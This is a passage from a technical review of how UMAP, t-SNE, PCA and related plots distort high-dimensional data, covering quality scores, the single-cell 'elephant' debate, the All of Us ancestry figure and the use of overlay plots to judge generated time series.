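where *s*ᵢ is the total weight of item *i*'s links, *m* is the number of random points per pull and *n* is the number of items. With *s* around 4, *m* = 5 and 70,000 digits, this is about 0.0003. In a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the intended weight averaged 0.9999 and the largest actual weight was 0.0043.

With so little repulsion, the best similarity for a pair is *w* divided by the sum of *w* and the repulsion weight, rather than *w* itself. For the weakest link in the example above, that is 0.16/0.1603, or 0.998. The best similarity is therefore close to 1 for practically every linked pair and 0 for every unlinked pair, so the weights from the first stage hardly matter. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this by reversing the weights of the worm data, so that the furthest of an item's neighbours got the strongest link. The plot looked much the same,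 and they thought it slightly better.

They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, which required no dimension reduction. UMAP started from the original positions and shrank the width of the ring almost to a line. By the stated formula, this result had a loss of 70,235, while a layout with all the points infinitely far apart would have had a loss of 62,959. Minimising the stated loss would therefore have scattered the points.

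UMAP's plots are useful more because of negative sampling than because of its theory. Damrich and Hamprecht suggest that UMAP works well because the sampling keeps total attraction and total repulsion roughly equal. Böhm and colleagues wrote a version that minimises UMAP's stated loss without sampling, and repulsion dominated its plots of the digits. They call UMAP's condensed clusters a "serendipitous" consequence of negative sampling.

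### From t-SNE to UMAP by one multiplier

t-SNE strengthens attraction temporarily during early exaggeration. Böhm and colleagues left a multiplier on until the end and found that this one number could turn a t-SNE plot into something very like a UMAP plot. They measured neighbour preservation, the share of an item's nearest neighbours in the full data that are still its nearest neighbours in the plot, for 15 neighbours. The results for 70,000 handwritten digits were as follows.

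| Multiplier | Most similar method | Appearance of the plot | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard t-SNE | Ten clusters with little space between them | 34% |
| 4 | UMAP | Smaller clusters, wide gaps, similar digits grouped together | 12% |
| 30 | ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks | Clusters joined to one another | 6% |

Neighbour preservation fell in the same way in all nine datasets. A stronger pull between neighbours preserves fewer of them because it compresses the whole cluster. Each point then ends up beside many items that are only loosely similar to it, and its true neighbours can no longer be told apart from them.

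*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) explains why the two methods are related. t-SNE divides each similarity by the sum of the similarities of all pairs, which ends up at about 7 million for the digits. Negative sampling in effect replaces that sum with a fixed number, the number of pairs divided by *m*, which is 490 million for the same data. Linked points then have to be closer together, so that their similarities are large enough to make up for the larger divisor. By changing the fixed number, Damrich and colleagues produced plots like t-SNE's, plots like UMAP's, and others in between.

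The fixed number grows with the square of the number of items, while t-SNE's sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, so the two methods should differ most on large datasets. If a UMAP plot shows wider gaps than a t-SNE plot of the same data, the extra width comes from the method and is not further evidence that the clusters are distinct.

### Density and the distances between clusters

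UMAP discards most information about density in its first stage, because every item's weights add up to the same total whether its neighbours are near or far. Damrich and Hamprecht cite work by Narayan and colleagues which found that UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones. UMAP also contracts the ring, where the density is uniform. In real data, one group of worm cells, the seam cells, clearly varied in two directions in a PCA plot, but UMAP drew them almost as a line, so a reader might conclude that they differed in only one respect.

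The network also contains little information about how far apart clusters are. If no point in one cluster is among the nearest neighbours of a point in another, all the weights between the two clusters are zero, and they stay zero if the distance between the clusters doubles. De Bodt and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting the distances between clusters in UMAP and t-SNE plots.

McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP preserves more of the data's overall arrangement than t-SNE does. In a set of fashion images, for example, UMAP separated clothing from footwear more clearly. Kobak and Linderman attribute this advantage to UMAP's starting positions, because t-SNE gains it too when its own starting positions are informative.

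### A developmental path shown as clusters

Some data have no distinct groups, or have groups that are stages of a continuous process. Böhm and colleagues simulated such data with 20 round clusters in a row, each six standard deviations from the last. From a random start, standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but lost their order entirely. With a multiplier of 30, the row reappeared but the individual clusters almost vanished.

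De Bodt and colleagues observed the same conflict in cells from lab-grown brain organoids. Researchers had collected the cells at seven points over four months of growth, so a good plot should show a path from young cells to mature ones. Laplacian eigenmaps showed this path, and the first axis corresponded to developmental time. This method keeps linked points as close together as it can without letting them all collapse into one spot, and it lies at the far end of the spectrum, beyond ForceAtlas2. UMAP, and especially t-SNE, showed separate clusters instead of continuous development.

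Some of the gaps could reflect the pauses between collections. But the other methods showed a path through the same cells, so the data contained continuity that the UMAP plot left out. A biologist who saw only the UMAP plot might have looked for several populations of cells instead of one at different ages.

Böhm and colleagues recommend UMAP over standard t-SNE for continuous structures. Their advice can be right even though it seems to contradict this example, since UMAP has more attraction than t-SNE but less than ForceAtlas2, which did show the path. A biologist could use t-SNE with a multiplier of 30 to look for a path, but would need a second plot with less attraction to examine each cell's closest neighbours.

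### Impostors, added points and outliers

Bergam and colleagues designed their impostor datasets to expose a weakness of t-SNE. The impostors have much weaker clusters than the original data but produce the same plot. UMAP has a similar weakness because of its formulas. Adding the same constant to every distance also adds it to ρᵢ, so *d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ does not change and neither does the network. UMAP can therefore produce identical plots from nearly equal distances and very unequal ones.

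Bergam and colleagues made their impostor from blood cells by adding the constant to the squared distances, so it does not fit UMAP's rule exactly. But because every cell keeps its nearest neighbours, UMAP would link the same cells as in the real data, with different weights. Damrich and Hamprecht's result implies that the weights make little difference, so the impostor's clusters should look about as distinct in UMAP as the real ones.

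A single point added at the average of the data should do less harm in UMAP than in t-SNE, where it can take most of an item's affinity from the item's own cluster. UMAP caps the weight of each link at 1. With 15 neighbours, an item's links have a total weight of 3.9, so the added point can take only about a quarter of that total, and the item keeps 14 other links. The added point would still be linked to members of both clusters and would pull them towards each other.

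UMAP can hide outliers because it always gives the link between an item and its nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however distant that neighbour is. An impossible patient record is therefore linked to the nearest plausible record as strongly as two nearly identical records are to each other, and the plot may place it at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

### The All of Us figure

The best-known dispute over a UMAP plot concerns human ancestry. All of Us is a US research programme that aims to enrol at least a million people. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (All of Us Research Program Genomics Investigators, 2024, *Nature*) described the genomes of 245,388 participants. One figure included a UMAP plot based on principal components of the genomes, with each point coloured by the participant's self-described race. The groups included 125,843 white participants, 50,064 Black or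 African American participants and 9,216 who belonged to more than one population. The colours appeared to form well-defined clusters. A second panel coloured the same plot by ethnicity. A third panel, which did not use UMAP, showed the proportion of each person's ancestry from each of six reference groups.

Kozlov (2024), in *'All of Us' genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, reported the reaction within days. Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory said many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and ethnicity are closely aligned with genetics. Alexander Bick, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis.

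Irizarry tested the objection on public genomes from five populations: British people, Spaniards, Yoruba people from Nigeria, African Americans and Puerto Ricans. Many people in the last two groups have both European and West African ancestors. UMAP divided these two groups into two distinct clusters, one mostly African American and the other mostly Puerto Rican. In the PCA plot, the same people were spread between the Europeans and the Yoruba without a clear break.

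PCA suits this question because it is linear. A person who inherited about half their DNA from each of two populations is expected to fall about halfway between them. UMAP positions each person using only their nearest neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues note that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

The clusters partly reflected real structure, since the Europeans and the Yoruba were also separate in Irizarry's PCA plot. The gaps were misleading because people of mixed ancestry should have filled them, and so was the apparent match between those gaps and racial categories. Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry* describes a later analysis of All of Us data that found gradual variation cutting across the categories, with most genetic variance within racial and ethnic groups.

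Yudell and Hammonds (2024) objected to the use of racial categories to represent genetic diversity, rather than to UMAP. They pointed to a 2023 report by the US National Academies that had advised against using race as a proxy for genetic variation. A PCA plot would have shown the people in between more faithfully, but it would still have been open to this objection if it used the same colours.

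## Measuring how much a plot has lost

People can't tell whether a plot of gene-expression profiles is accurate by looking at the table of data, but a computer can compare the distances and neighbours in the plot with those in the full data. Explained variance applies only to linear methods such as PCA, so comparing PCA with t-SNE and UMAP requires other scores. Venna, Peltonen and colleagues (2010), in *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, cite a survey of 69 papers on dimensionality reduction from 2000 to 2006, of which 28 offered only pictures, rather than scores, as evidence of quality.

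### The main scores

Neighbour preservation, the score that fell as Böhm and colleagues strengthened the attraction in t-SNE, is the share of nearest neighbours that a plot keeps. If *N*ᵢ is the set of the *k* items nearest to item *i* in the data, *P*ᵢ is the set of the *k* nearest in the plot, and *n* is the number of items, then

*Q*(*k*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᵢ ∩ *P*ᵢ| / *k*.

A plot with all its points in random positions would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, because each of the other *n* − 1 items is equally likely to land among the *k* nearest. With 10,000 items, that is 0.1% for ten neighbours but 50% for 5,000. To compare neighbourhoods of different sizes, de Bodt and colleagues therefore correct for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

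*R*(*k*) = [*Q*(*k*) − *k*/(*n* − 1)] / [1 − *k*/(*n* − 1)].

Neighbour preservation treats all mistakes alike. If the plot replaces an item's tenth-nearest neighbour with its eleventh-nearest, the score falls as much as if the replacement came from the other end of the dataset. Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, use two scores that take the size of the mistake into account. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close in the plot but not in the data:

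*T*(*k*) = 1 − 2 / [*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ [*r*(*i*, *j*) − *k*].

The inner sum runs over the false neighbours *j* of item *i*, and *r*(*i*, *j*) is the rank of *j* by distance from *i* in the full data. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close in the data but not in the plot. Its formula is the same, except that the sum runs over the lost neighbours and the ranks come from the plot. The factor in front divides the sum by its largest possible value, so both scores lie between 0 and 1.

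High values of these two scores are easy to get. Venna and Kaski found that random neighbourhoods score about 0.5, and a plot can score much higher without keeping a single neighbour. If each of 10,000 items has ten neighbours in the plot, all of them false, with an average rank of 100 in the data, neighbour preservation is zero. Trustworthiness is still 0.99, because an item ranked 100th out of 9,999 is fairly close.

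The fourth score, distance correlation, is Pearson's correlation between two items' distance in the data and their distance in the plot, taken over all pairs. It mostly reflects the overall arrangement, because only a tiny share of pairs are close neighbours.

### A ring of eight items

Take eight items spaced evenly around a ring and numbered in order, so that each item's two nearest neighbours are the ones beside it. To keep the arithmetic short, the plot will have one dimension instead of two. One way to make it is to cut the ring between items 8 and 1 and straighten it into a line. Another is to press the ring flat, as PCA would. (The ring is turned by ten degrees first, so that no two points coincide.)

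In the cut ring, items 2 to 7 keep both neighbours. Item 1 keeps item 2 but loses item 8, which is now at the far end of the line, and gains item 3 as a false neighbour. Likewise, item 8 loses item 1 and gains item 6. The plot keeps 14 of the 16 neighbours, or 88%. With *n* = 8 and *k* = 2, the factor in front of the sums is 1/72. Each lost neighbour has rank 7 in the plot and adds 7 − 2 = 5, so continuity is 1 − 10/72. Each false neighbour ties for third and fourth place in the data. If its rank is counted as 3.5, it adds 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so trustworthiness is 1 − 3/72.

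| Score | Ring cut open | Ring pressed flat |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour preservation (chance level 0.29) | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Continuity | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Distance correlation | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Cutting the ring separates a few true neighbours, while flattening it puts items from opposite sides next to each other. The cut ring scores better on three measures, but the flattened ring has a slightly higher distance correlation because cutting puts items 1 and 8, which are neighbours on the original ring, as far apart as possible.

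Venna and colleagues show the same choice with a hollow sphere, which a method can either cut open and unfold or squash flat. They compare it to a search engine, which can return irrelevant pages or miss relevant ones. The person using the plot should decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake, and the best plot is then the one with the lowest weighted total. Neighbour preservation cannot help with this decision. When both neighbourhoods have *k* members, every false neighbour takes the place of a lost one, so the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent.

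Venna and Kaski argue that trustworthiness often matters more than continuity, because viewers notice which points are close together in a plot. This also applies to checking generated data, because a bad sample can look realistic if the plot gives it real items as false neighbours. A lost neighbour may raise a false alarm, but someone can investigate it.

### Six methods on four datasets

De Bodt and colleagues calculated these scores for the four datasets whose PCA plots they had examined. Besides PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, they tested multidimensional scaling, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, which applies multidimensional scaling to distances based on random walks through the network of neighbours. The table gives neighbour preservation for ten neighbours, followed by distance correlation.

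| Method | Mouse brain cells | Organoid cells | Human genotypes | Wikipedia paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2%, 0.92 | 2%, 0.88 | 4%, 0.83 | 0%, 0.32 |
| Multidimensional scaling | 4%, 0.88 | 4%, 0.89 | 4%, 0.70 | 0%, 0.63 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 11%, 0.25 | 7%, 0.73 | 4%, 0.30 | 1%, 0.18 |
| PHATE | 19%, 0.34 | 14%, 0.72 | 12%, 0.65 | 2%, 0.14 |
| t-SNE | 46%, 0.45 | 38%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.68 | 26%, 0.27 |
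| UMAP | 25%, 0.53 | 21%, 0.64 | 14%, 0.46 | 8%, 0.23 |

t-SNE kept the most neighbours in every dataset, and either PCA or multidimensional scaling had the highest distance correlation. For the mouse cells, the chance level of neighbour preservation is 0.04%, so t-SNE did over 1,000 times better than chance and still lost more than half of the neighbours. The actual loss is larger for both sets of cells, because neighbours that had already changed in the reduction to 50 principal components do not count as lost.

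A plot can have the best score without being useful. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, multidimensional scaling had by far the highest distance correlation, 0.63, but its plot was a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. The t-SNE plot had a correlation of only 0.27, but its clusters matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

### Why no single score settles the matter

Even two scores for the same property can rank methods differently. De Bodt and colleagues also calculated σ-distortion, which uses the ratio ρ between each pair's distance in the plot and its distance in the data. The score is the average of (ρ/ρ̄ − 1)², where ρ̄ is the mean ratio. Lower is better, and a perfect scale drawing would score 0 because all its ratios would be equal. By this measure t-SNE preserved distances better than PCA in all four datasets. For the mouse cells, t-SNE scored 0.19 and PCA 0.34, although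 PCA's distance correlation was twice as high. This is probably because PCA puts many dissimilar items almost on the same spot. Such pairs have ratios close to zero, which raise σ-distortion sharply, while the correlation can stay high as long as the large groups are in the right places.

Scores for clusters have their own assumptions. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted points from the surfaces of five spheres, one inside another. The silhouette score rewards compact, distinct groups, so it favoured a UMAP plot that turned the spheres into separate blobs. A second score compares the centres of the groups. All five spheres have the same centre, so it favoured plots in which the groups overlapped, and a random projection came first. The paper's own score, which compares angles between points in different groups, favoured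 a plot that kept the nesting. However, the method that made this plot works by minimising that score, so the result is weaker support for the score than it seems.

De Bodt and colleagues combine neighbourhoods of all sizes into a single number by averaging *R*(*k*) over every *k*. t-SNE ranks first by this measure in all four datasets. But the average weights each *k* by 1/*k*, which favours small neighbourhoods, and a researcher interested in the overall layout could reasonably choose other weights.

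There is also no agreed threshold for a good enough plot. The chance level is a lower limit, but nobody knows the best score that any two-dimensional plot of a given dataset could reach. t-SNE's 26% for the Wikipedia paragraphs might be close to that maximum or far below it. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* similarly asks what a stress of 0.2 means, where stress measures the overall mismatch between distances. It adds that trustworthiness and continuity depend on *k*, and that it is unclear whether *k* should match the perplexity in t-SNE or the number of neighbours in UMAP.

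How much loss is acceptable also depends on the question. A plot can lose most exact neighbours and still show whether generated cells fall among real cells of the right type, as long as the new neighbours are of the same type. But finding memorised patient records requires each record's single closest match, and a plot that keeps 46% of the neighbours would be unreliable for that.

### An elephant made of cells

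The best-known dispute over these scores is in single-cell biology, where two-dimensional plots are almost universal. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that such plots distort the data so badly that they are counterproductive even for exploration. Their datasets included neurons from the mouse hypothalamus and motor cortex, mouse embryos, and cultured stem cells.

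They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot and in the gene data, using the Jaccard distance:

*J* = 1 − |*N* ∩ *P*| / |*N* ∪ *P*|.

The average Jaccard distance, where 1 means no shared neighbours, was consistently above 0.7 for t-SNE and UMAP. This measure makes the loss sound worse than the percentage of neighbours preserved does. For example, two lists of 30 cells that share 14 contain 46 different cells between them, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 14/46, or 0.70, even though 47% of the neighbours are preserved. Some of the loss came from first reducing the data to 50 principal components, which changed many neighbours before t-SNE or UMAP ran.

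The plots preserved relations between larger groups no better. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by their average distance from it, both in the data and in the plots, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.4 or less. In one set of embryo cells, they also found more than 2.5 million small groups whose members were all equally far from one another. The cells were very similar in some groups and very different in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way, so a viewer could not have told them apart.

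Biologists often merge cells from two experiments and use an overlay plot to check whether the two sets mix. Chari and Pachter also tested this check. They merged two collections of pancreatic cells with each of two programs and calculated how many of each cell's neighbours came from its own collection. Both programs had mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP plots one result looked well mixed and the other looked separate. A researcher choosing between the programs by eye would have preferred one because of a difference that the plots had introduced.

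Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving the distances between cells as closely as possible. In three datasets, the elephant preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the amount of variation within each type better. They concluded that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary.

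Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the experiment on the same three datasets and got the same results. They objected to the choice of measures, since both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. (Kobak is also a co-author of the six-method comparison, so the two papers are not fully independent.) They added four measures of neighbours and clusters:

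- The type of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot predicted its own type with over 90% accuracy for t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62% for PCA and the elephant.
- Neighbour preservation was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two. No method reached 40%.
- The silhouette score of the cell types was more than 0.3 higher for t-SNE and UMAP.
- Clusters found in the t-SNE and UMAP plots matched the cell types much better, by more than 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

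Biologists had originally defined the cell types by clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose true types they knew, and the conclusions did not change.

### What the two sides disagree about

The two papers largely agree on the measurements. A plot that keeps between 15% and 40% of the neighbours has a Jaccard distance between about 0.92 and 0.75, which fits Chari and Pachter's figures. Both papers also hold that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use the plots for further calculations.

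Lause and colleagues seem to contradict Chari and Pachter on one result. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its type less accurately in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data, while Lause and colleagues found that two-dimensional plots did as well as the full gene data or better. But both results could be right, because the first test used 50 neighbours and the second used ten, and the datasets were mostly different.

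Lause and colleagues have the stronger argument about the elephant plot. A plot is not arbitrary if a cell's type can be predicted from its neighbours over 90% of the time, and the elephant failed that test. Their silhouette result is harder to interpret. The cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the gene data, which Lause and colleagues take as a sign that distances in the full data are a poor guide to cell types. The scores may also be higher because the plots exaggerate the gaps between cell types, as Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE can.

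However, Lause and colleagues discuss only the elephant in their reply, and say explicitly that they do not discuss the rest of the paper, which includes the test with merged cells. That test matters more than the elephant for anyone comparing real and generated data in one plot. The high accuracy for cell types does not address it, because a plot can put the right types in the right places for each of two sets of cells and still show the wrong amount of mixing between the sets.

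The remaining disagreement is about using the plots for exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, such as that a cluster is distinct or a batch of data is faulty, and then checking those hypotheses in the full data. Chari and Pachter had already argued that viewers cannot know which features of a plot to ignore, and tend to adjust the settings until the picture matches their expectations. They prefer displays made for one question at a time, such as a heatmap of the genes that define each cluster. Neither paper tested how well people separate real patterns from false ones. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) still describes t-SNE and UMAP as both central to modern biology and controversial.

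### Running the method many times

A score describes one plot, but running the same program again with the same data and settings can produce a different one. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* measured this variation for UMAP on 31 datasets, with 1,000 runs for each of the smaller ones. Because rotating a plot doesn't change its meaning, the researchers aligned each run with a reference run and then measured how far its points were from their positions there. These distances varied greatly between datasets. For one set of points arranged in circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

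To remedy this, they plot each point at its median position over all the aligned runs. The median plot of the circles showed the real clusters, and across the 31 datasets median plots scored about as well as single runs on most measures. They also colour each point by how much it moves between runs, or draw an ellipse around it that covers most of its positions. They have not yet tested whether these displays make people more cautious.

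Rerunning UMAP doesn't expose a mistake that it makes every time, such as the false patches in the three-dimensional Gaussian cloud. An analyst who saw the same patches in each run would have become more confident in patterns that came from chance differences between the points. The researchers therefore changed the data slightly before each run by adding random noise or leaving out some items. Noise of 1% to 5% weakened the false patches with little effect on the quality scores. Stronger noise damaged fine detail but improved several scores for clusters and overall layout.

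### Changing the data on purpose

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, apply the same idea to PCA, multidimensional scaling, t-SNE and UMAP. They alter the data by drawing a new sample from it, duplicating some of the most unusual items, or adding noise. They make ten altered copies at each of several strengths, plot them, and track how trustworthiness, continuity and other scores change.

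t-SNE usually scored higher than UMAP on five datasets, but a high score did not make its plots stable. In a set of 2,700 blood cells, duplicating unusual cells equal to 2% of the data was enough to scatter one cell type among another. t-SNE's trustworthiness fell but stayed above UMAP's throughout, so an analyst who looked only at the ranking of the methods would have missed the change.

PCA was even more sensitive in a dataset of developing worm cells. The original plot showed several paths along which different neurons mature. After Hasan and colleagues duplicated just 1% of the cells, only one path remained clearly visible. With multidimensional scaling, more paths appeared when they duplicated 10%, probably because the duplicates gave more weight to rare cells. On the original data, multidimensional scaling scored better than PCA on most measures, but the paths were easier to see in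 the PCA plot. None of the scores measured whether a person could distinguish the paths.

How much a plot changes when the data are resampled is also different from how much it has lost. When Hasan and colleagues repeatedly resampled one dataset, distances varied much more in UMAP plots than in t-SNE plots, although the two methods had similar average trustworthiness. The UMAP arrangements differed but preserved local neighbourhoods about equally well. Hasan and colleagues set no universal limit for acceptable change, because a shift that hardly matters for an overview could ruin a search for outliers.

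A pattern that survives such tests may still be exaggerated. Independent noise has little effect on a t-SNE plot of data with many dimensions, so two clusters that barely differ could stay far apart in the plot however many times an analyst reruns t-SNE with added noise. To find out how distinct the clusters are, the analyst would have to compare the distances within and between them in the full data.

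## Judging generated data from two-dimensional plots

When people compare real and generated data in a two-dimensional overlay plot, the information lost in the plot can hide a difference between the two sets or create a false one. Researchers who generate artificial time series have relied on such plots since at least 2019, and their papers show several ways the plots mislead.

### How an overlay plot comes about

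*Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2019) introduced TimeGAN, a GAN for series with several variables, and compared its output with real series in PCA and t-SNE plots, alongside numerical tests. *Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications* (Esteve and Zanin, 2026) still describes this kind of plot as the most common check in the literature.

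*TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild*, an unofficial rewrite of the TimeGAN software, contains the whole procedure as code:

1. Rescale each variable so that its values run from 0 to 1, and cut the record into windows of 24 time steps.
2. Pick up to 1,000 real windows at random and take the same number of generated ones.
3. Summarise each window as a single list of numbers.
4. Reduce the lists to two dimensions. For PCA, the program calculates the components from the real windows and projects the generated ones onto them. For t-SNE, it pools both sets and arranges them together.
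5. Draw the real windows as red points and the generated ones as blue points.

The viewer then judges how far the colours overlap. The code has no threshold for enough overlap.

Even small choices in the program affect the picture. It draws the red points first and the blue ones on top, each with an opacity of 20%. If ten red and ten blue points fall on the same spot, the spot looks about 89% blue and 10% red, so a perfect mixture in a dense region looks like a surplus of generated data. The program also stops t-SNE after 300 steps, while the library's default is 1,000. The first 250 steps are used for early exaggeration, which leaves only 50 for the ordinary arrangement.

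The real windows also overlap. Each starts one time step after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 steps, and t-SNE will tend to arrange them in threads. Windows that a model generates separately need not form threads, even if every window is realistic, and a viewer could mistake the absence of threads for a fault.

### Swapped variables

The summary in the third step loses the most information. At each time step, *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* averages across all the variables. A common test dataset of household energy use has 28 variables, so a window of 24 steps contains 672 numbers, and the averaging reduces them to 24 before PCA or t-SNE runs.

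Suppose a patient's rescaled heart rate over three hours is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rescaled temperature is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Averaging the two variables at each hour gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A generated patient with the two curves swapped has the same averages, and so does one whose heart rate and temperature both stay at 0.5. All three patients would get the same coordinates in the PCA plot, and t-SNE would receive identical inputs for them. If a model swapped values between variables at every time step in every series, the overlay plot would not change.

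The averages keep some information about how variables move together. If all 28 rise and fall together, their average fluctuates much more than if they move independently. The plot might therefore show that a model had lost the relationships altogether, but not that it had assigned them to the wrong variables.

TSGM, a software library for generating time series, offers this averaging as an option but leaves it off by default. *Population Aware Diffusion for Time Series Generation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead applies t-SNE to the correlations between variables. A series with 28 variables gives a list of 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 correlations. Swapping heart rate and temperature would usually change this list, because the two correlate differently with the other variables. But an ordinary correlation stays the same if every temperature rises by ten degrees, so this plot could miss an error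 that the averages would reveal.

Li and colleagues also drew histograms of individual correlations, which need no dimension reduction. Earlier models tended to produce correlations close to 1 or −1 between outside temperature and kitchen temperature, unlike the real data. Someone who knows which relationship matters can learn more from its histogram than from a scatter plot of all 378 correlations.

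### Shuffled share prices

A plot can also miss the order of events. In *Fiaingen*, Rožanec, Mladenić and colleagues (2025) generated windows of 20 daily share prices with several methods. Their own methods turn each window into a network and take a random walk through it to produce new prices. As a control, they shuffled the prices within each real window, which keeps every value but destroys their order.

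They expected the shuffled prices to overlap strongly with the real ones in the t-SNE plot, and warned that this overlap "can be deceiving". Yet when their own methods' samples overlapped strongly with the real prices, they took this as a sign that the methods had preserved temporal structure. The shuffled prices undermine that argument, because they overlap well with the real ones despite having no temporal structure.

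One likely reason is that price levels dominate the distances. Shuffling a window of 20 prices around 100, with a standard deviation of 2, moves it by about 13 units, while a similar window of a share priced around 150 is about 224 units away. Unless the researcher rescales each window separately, a shuffled window stays very close to its original.

Rožanec and colleagues also trained a classifier on each kind of generated data and tested it on real prices. The classifier used the first 19 prices to predict whether the 20th would go up or down. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen rise a higher score than a randomly chosen fall, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The results for 255 shares were as follows.

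| Training data | Real and generated points in the t-SNE plot | AUC on real prices |
|---|---|---|
| Real prices | – | 0.85 |
| Network method | Strongly mixed | 0.75 |
| Conditional GAN | Noticeably separate | 0.75 |
| Shuffled prices | Strongly mixed | 0.71 |
| Structural time-series model | Noticeably separate | 0.63 |
| TimeGAN | Partly overlapping | 0.61 |

The conditional GAN looked much worse than the network method in the plot but was equally useful for training. On a smaller set of 160 shares, the GAN did worse, with 0.67 against the network method's 0.73. Shuffled prices were more useful than TimeGAN's in both comparisons.

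The classification task also has a weakness, since something simpler than the order of the prices may partly reveal the answer. An AUC of 0.85 is surprisingly high for predicting the direction of the next day's price, and a classifier trained on shuffled windows should not come close to it if the order mattered much. The table is therefore better evidence that the plots do not predict usefulness than that any of these methods reproduces how prices move.

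Before the comparison, Rožanec and colleagues had also used t-SNE overlay plots of the structural time-series model's output to choose its settings. If they misread those plots, they may have tested a worse version of the model than they could have.

### Flight delays in PCA and t-SNE

Esteve and Zanin generated time series of the average flight delay at an airport for each hour of the day. Each series has only 24 values of a single variable, so there was no need to average across variables. They trained TimeGAN and TimeVAE, a variational autoencoder, on 610 days of real data from each of 30 European airports.

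For arrivals at London Heathrow, the PCA plot showed only slight differences between real and generated days, but the t-SNE plot showed much more noticeable ones. Esteve and Zanin concluded that neither model had captured the real distribution. Someone who had made only the PCA plot could easily have accepted both models. The first two principal components probably reflect broad patterns, such as whether a day was bad overall, while t-SNE uses all 24 hours to find each day's neighbours.

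t-SNE is not the safer choice in general, though, because it can produce the same plot for a tiny difference as for a large one, as Bergam and colleagues proved with their impostor datasets. The Heathrow plot alone could not show how serious the problem was, so Esteve and Zanin trained a neural network to tell real days from generated ones. The network's median accuracy on TimeVAE's data was above 70% at every airport. TimeGAN's results varied more and were satisfactory at only a few airports.

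They also calculated each generated day's highest correlation with any real day. These correlations were high for both models, and TimeVAE's days in particular were often slightly modified versions of real ones. The plots had not clearly shown this. A simpler method based on known features of air traffic produced days that were harder to recognise and less similar to particular real days.

### Whether more overlap is better

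Two papers from 2026 disagree about what a good overlay plot should look like. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) add a correction step to existing GANs in *Preserving Temporal Dynamics in Time Series Generation*. The GAN proposes the next value of a series, and the correction tends to reject it if the change from the previous value is rare in the real data. In their t-SNE plots, the corrected series overlapped more with the real ones, which they took as evidence that the correction works.

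One of Lin and colleagues' plots compares TimeGAN's output with solutions of the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. They saw noticeable deviations before the correction, but a classifier trained to spot the generated series was only about 1.3 percentage points better than chance. Either the classifier was too weak or the plot made a very small difference look important. The corrected series also followed the originals extremely closely, with an *R*² of 0.998, where 1 would mean that every value was identical, so some of the extra overlap in the plot may come from near-copying.

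In *REGEN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated data for 12 datasets, including traffic, electricity use and cloud computing. The real and generated points were close but did not fully overlap. They call this "arguably favorable", reasoning that samples overlapping the most common real series would add little to a training set, while samples in sparse regions could represent situations missing from the small real dataset.

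Both views are reasonable for different purposes. Samples from a model that matches the data distribution should overlap with the real data as well as a second batch of real data would. A model meant to widen a training set may have good reason to produce samples outside the real cloud. But those samples could be rare, plausible series or impossible ones, and both look the same in the plot. If researchers decide what counts as success after seeing the plot, they can interpret almost any result as support for their model.

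Reference plots would make overlap harder to misread. Researchers could split the real data into two halves and plot one over the other to show how much overlap to expect from a perfect model. They could then add a deliberately damaged version of the real data, such as Rožanec and colleagues' shuffled prices. If the damaged data overlap with the first half as much as the second half does, overlap in that plot is no evidence that the model has learned whatever the damage destroyed.

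### How people read these plots

Few experiments have tested how people judge two-dimensional plots. The four described here did not use overlay plots of real and generated data, but they show how much judgements depend on the viewer and the task.

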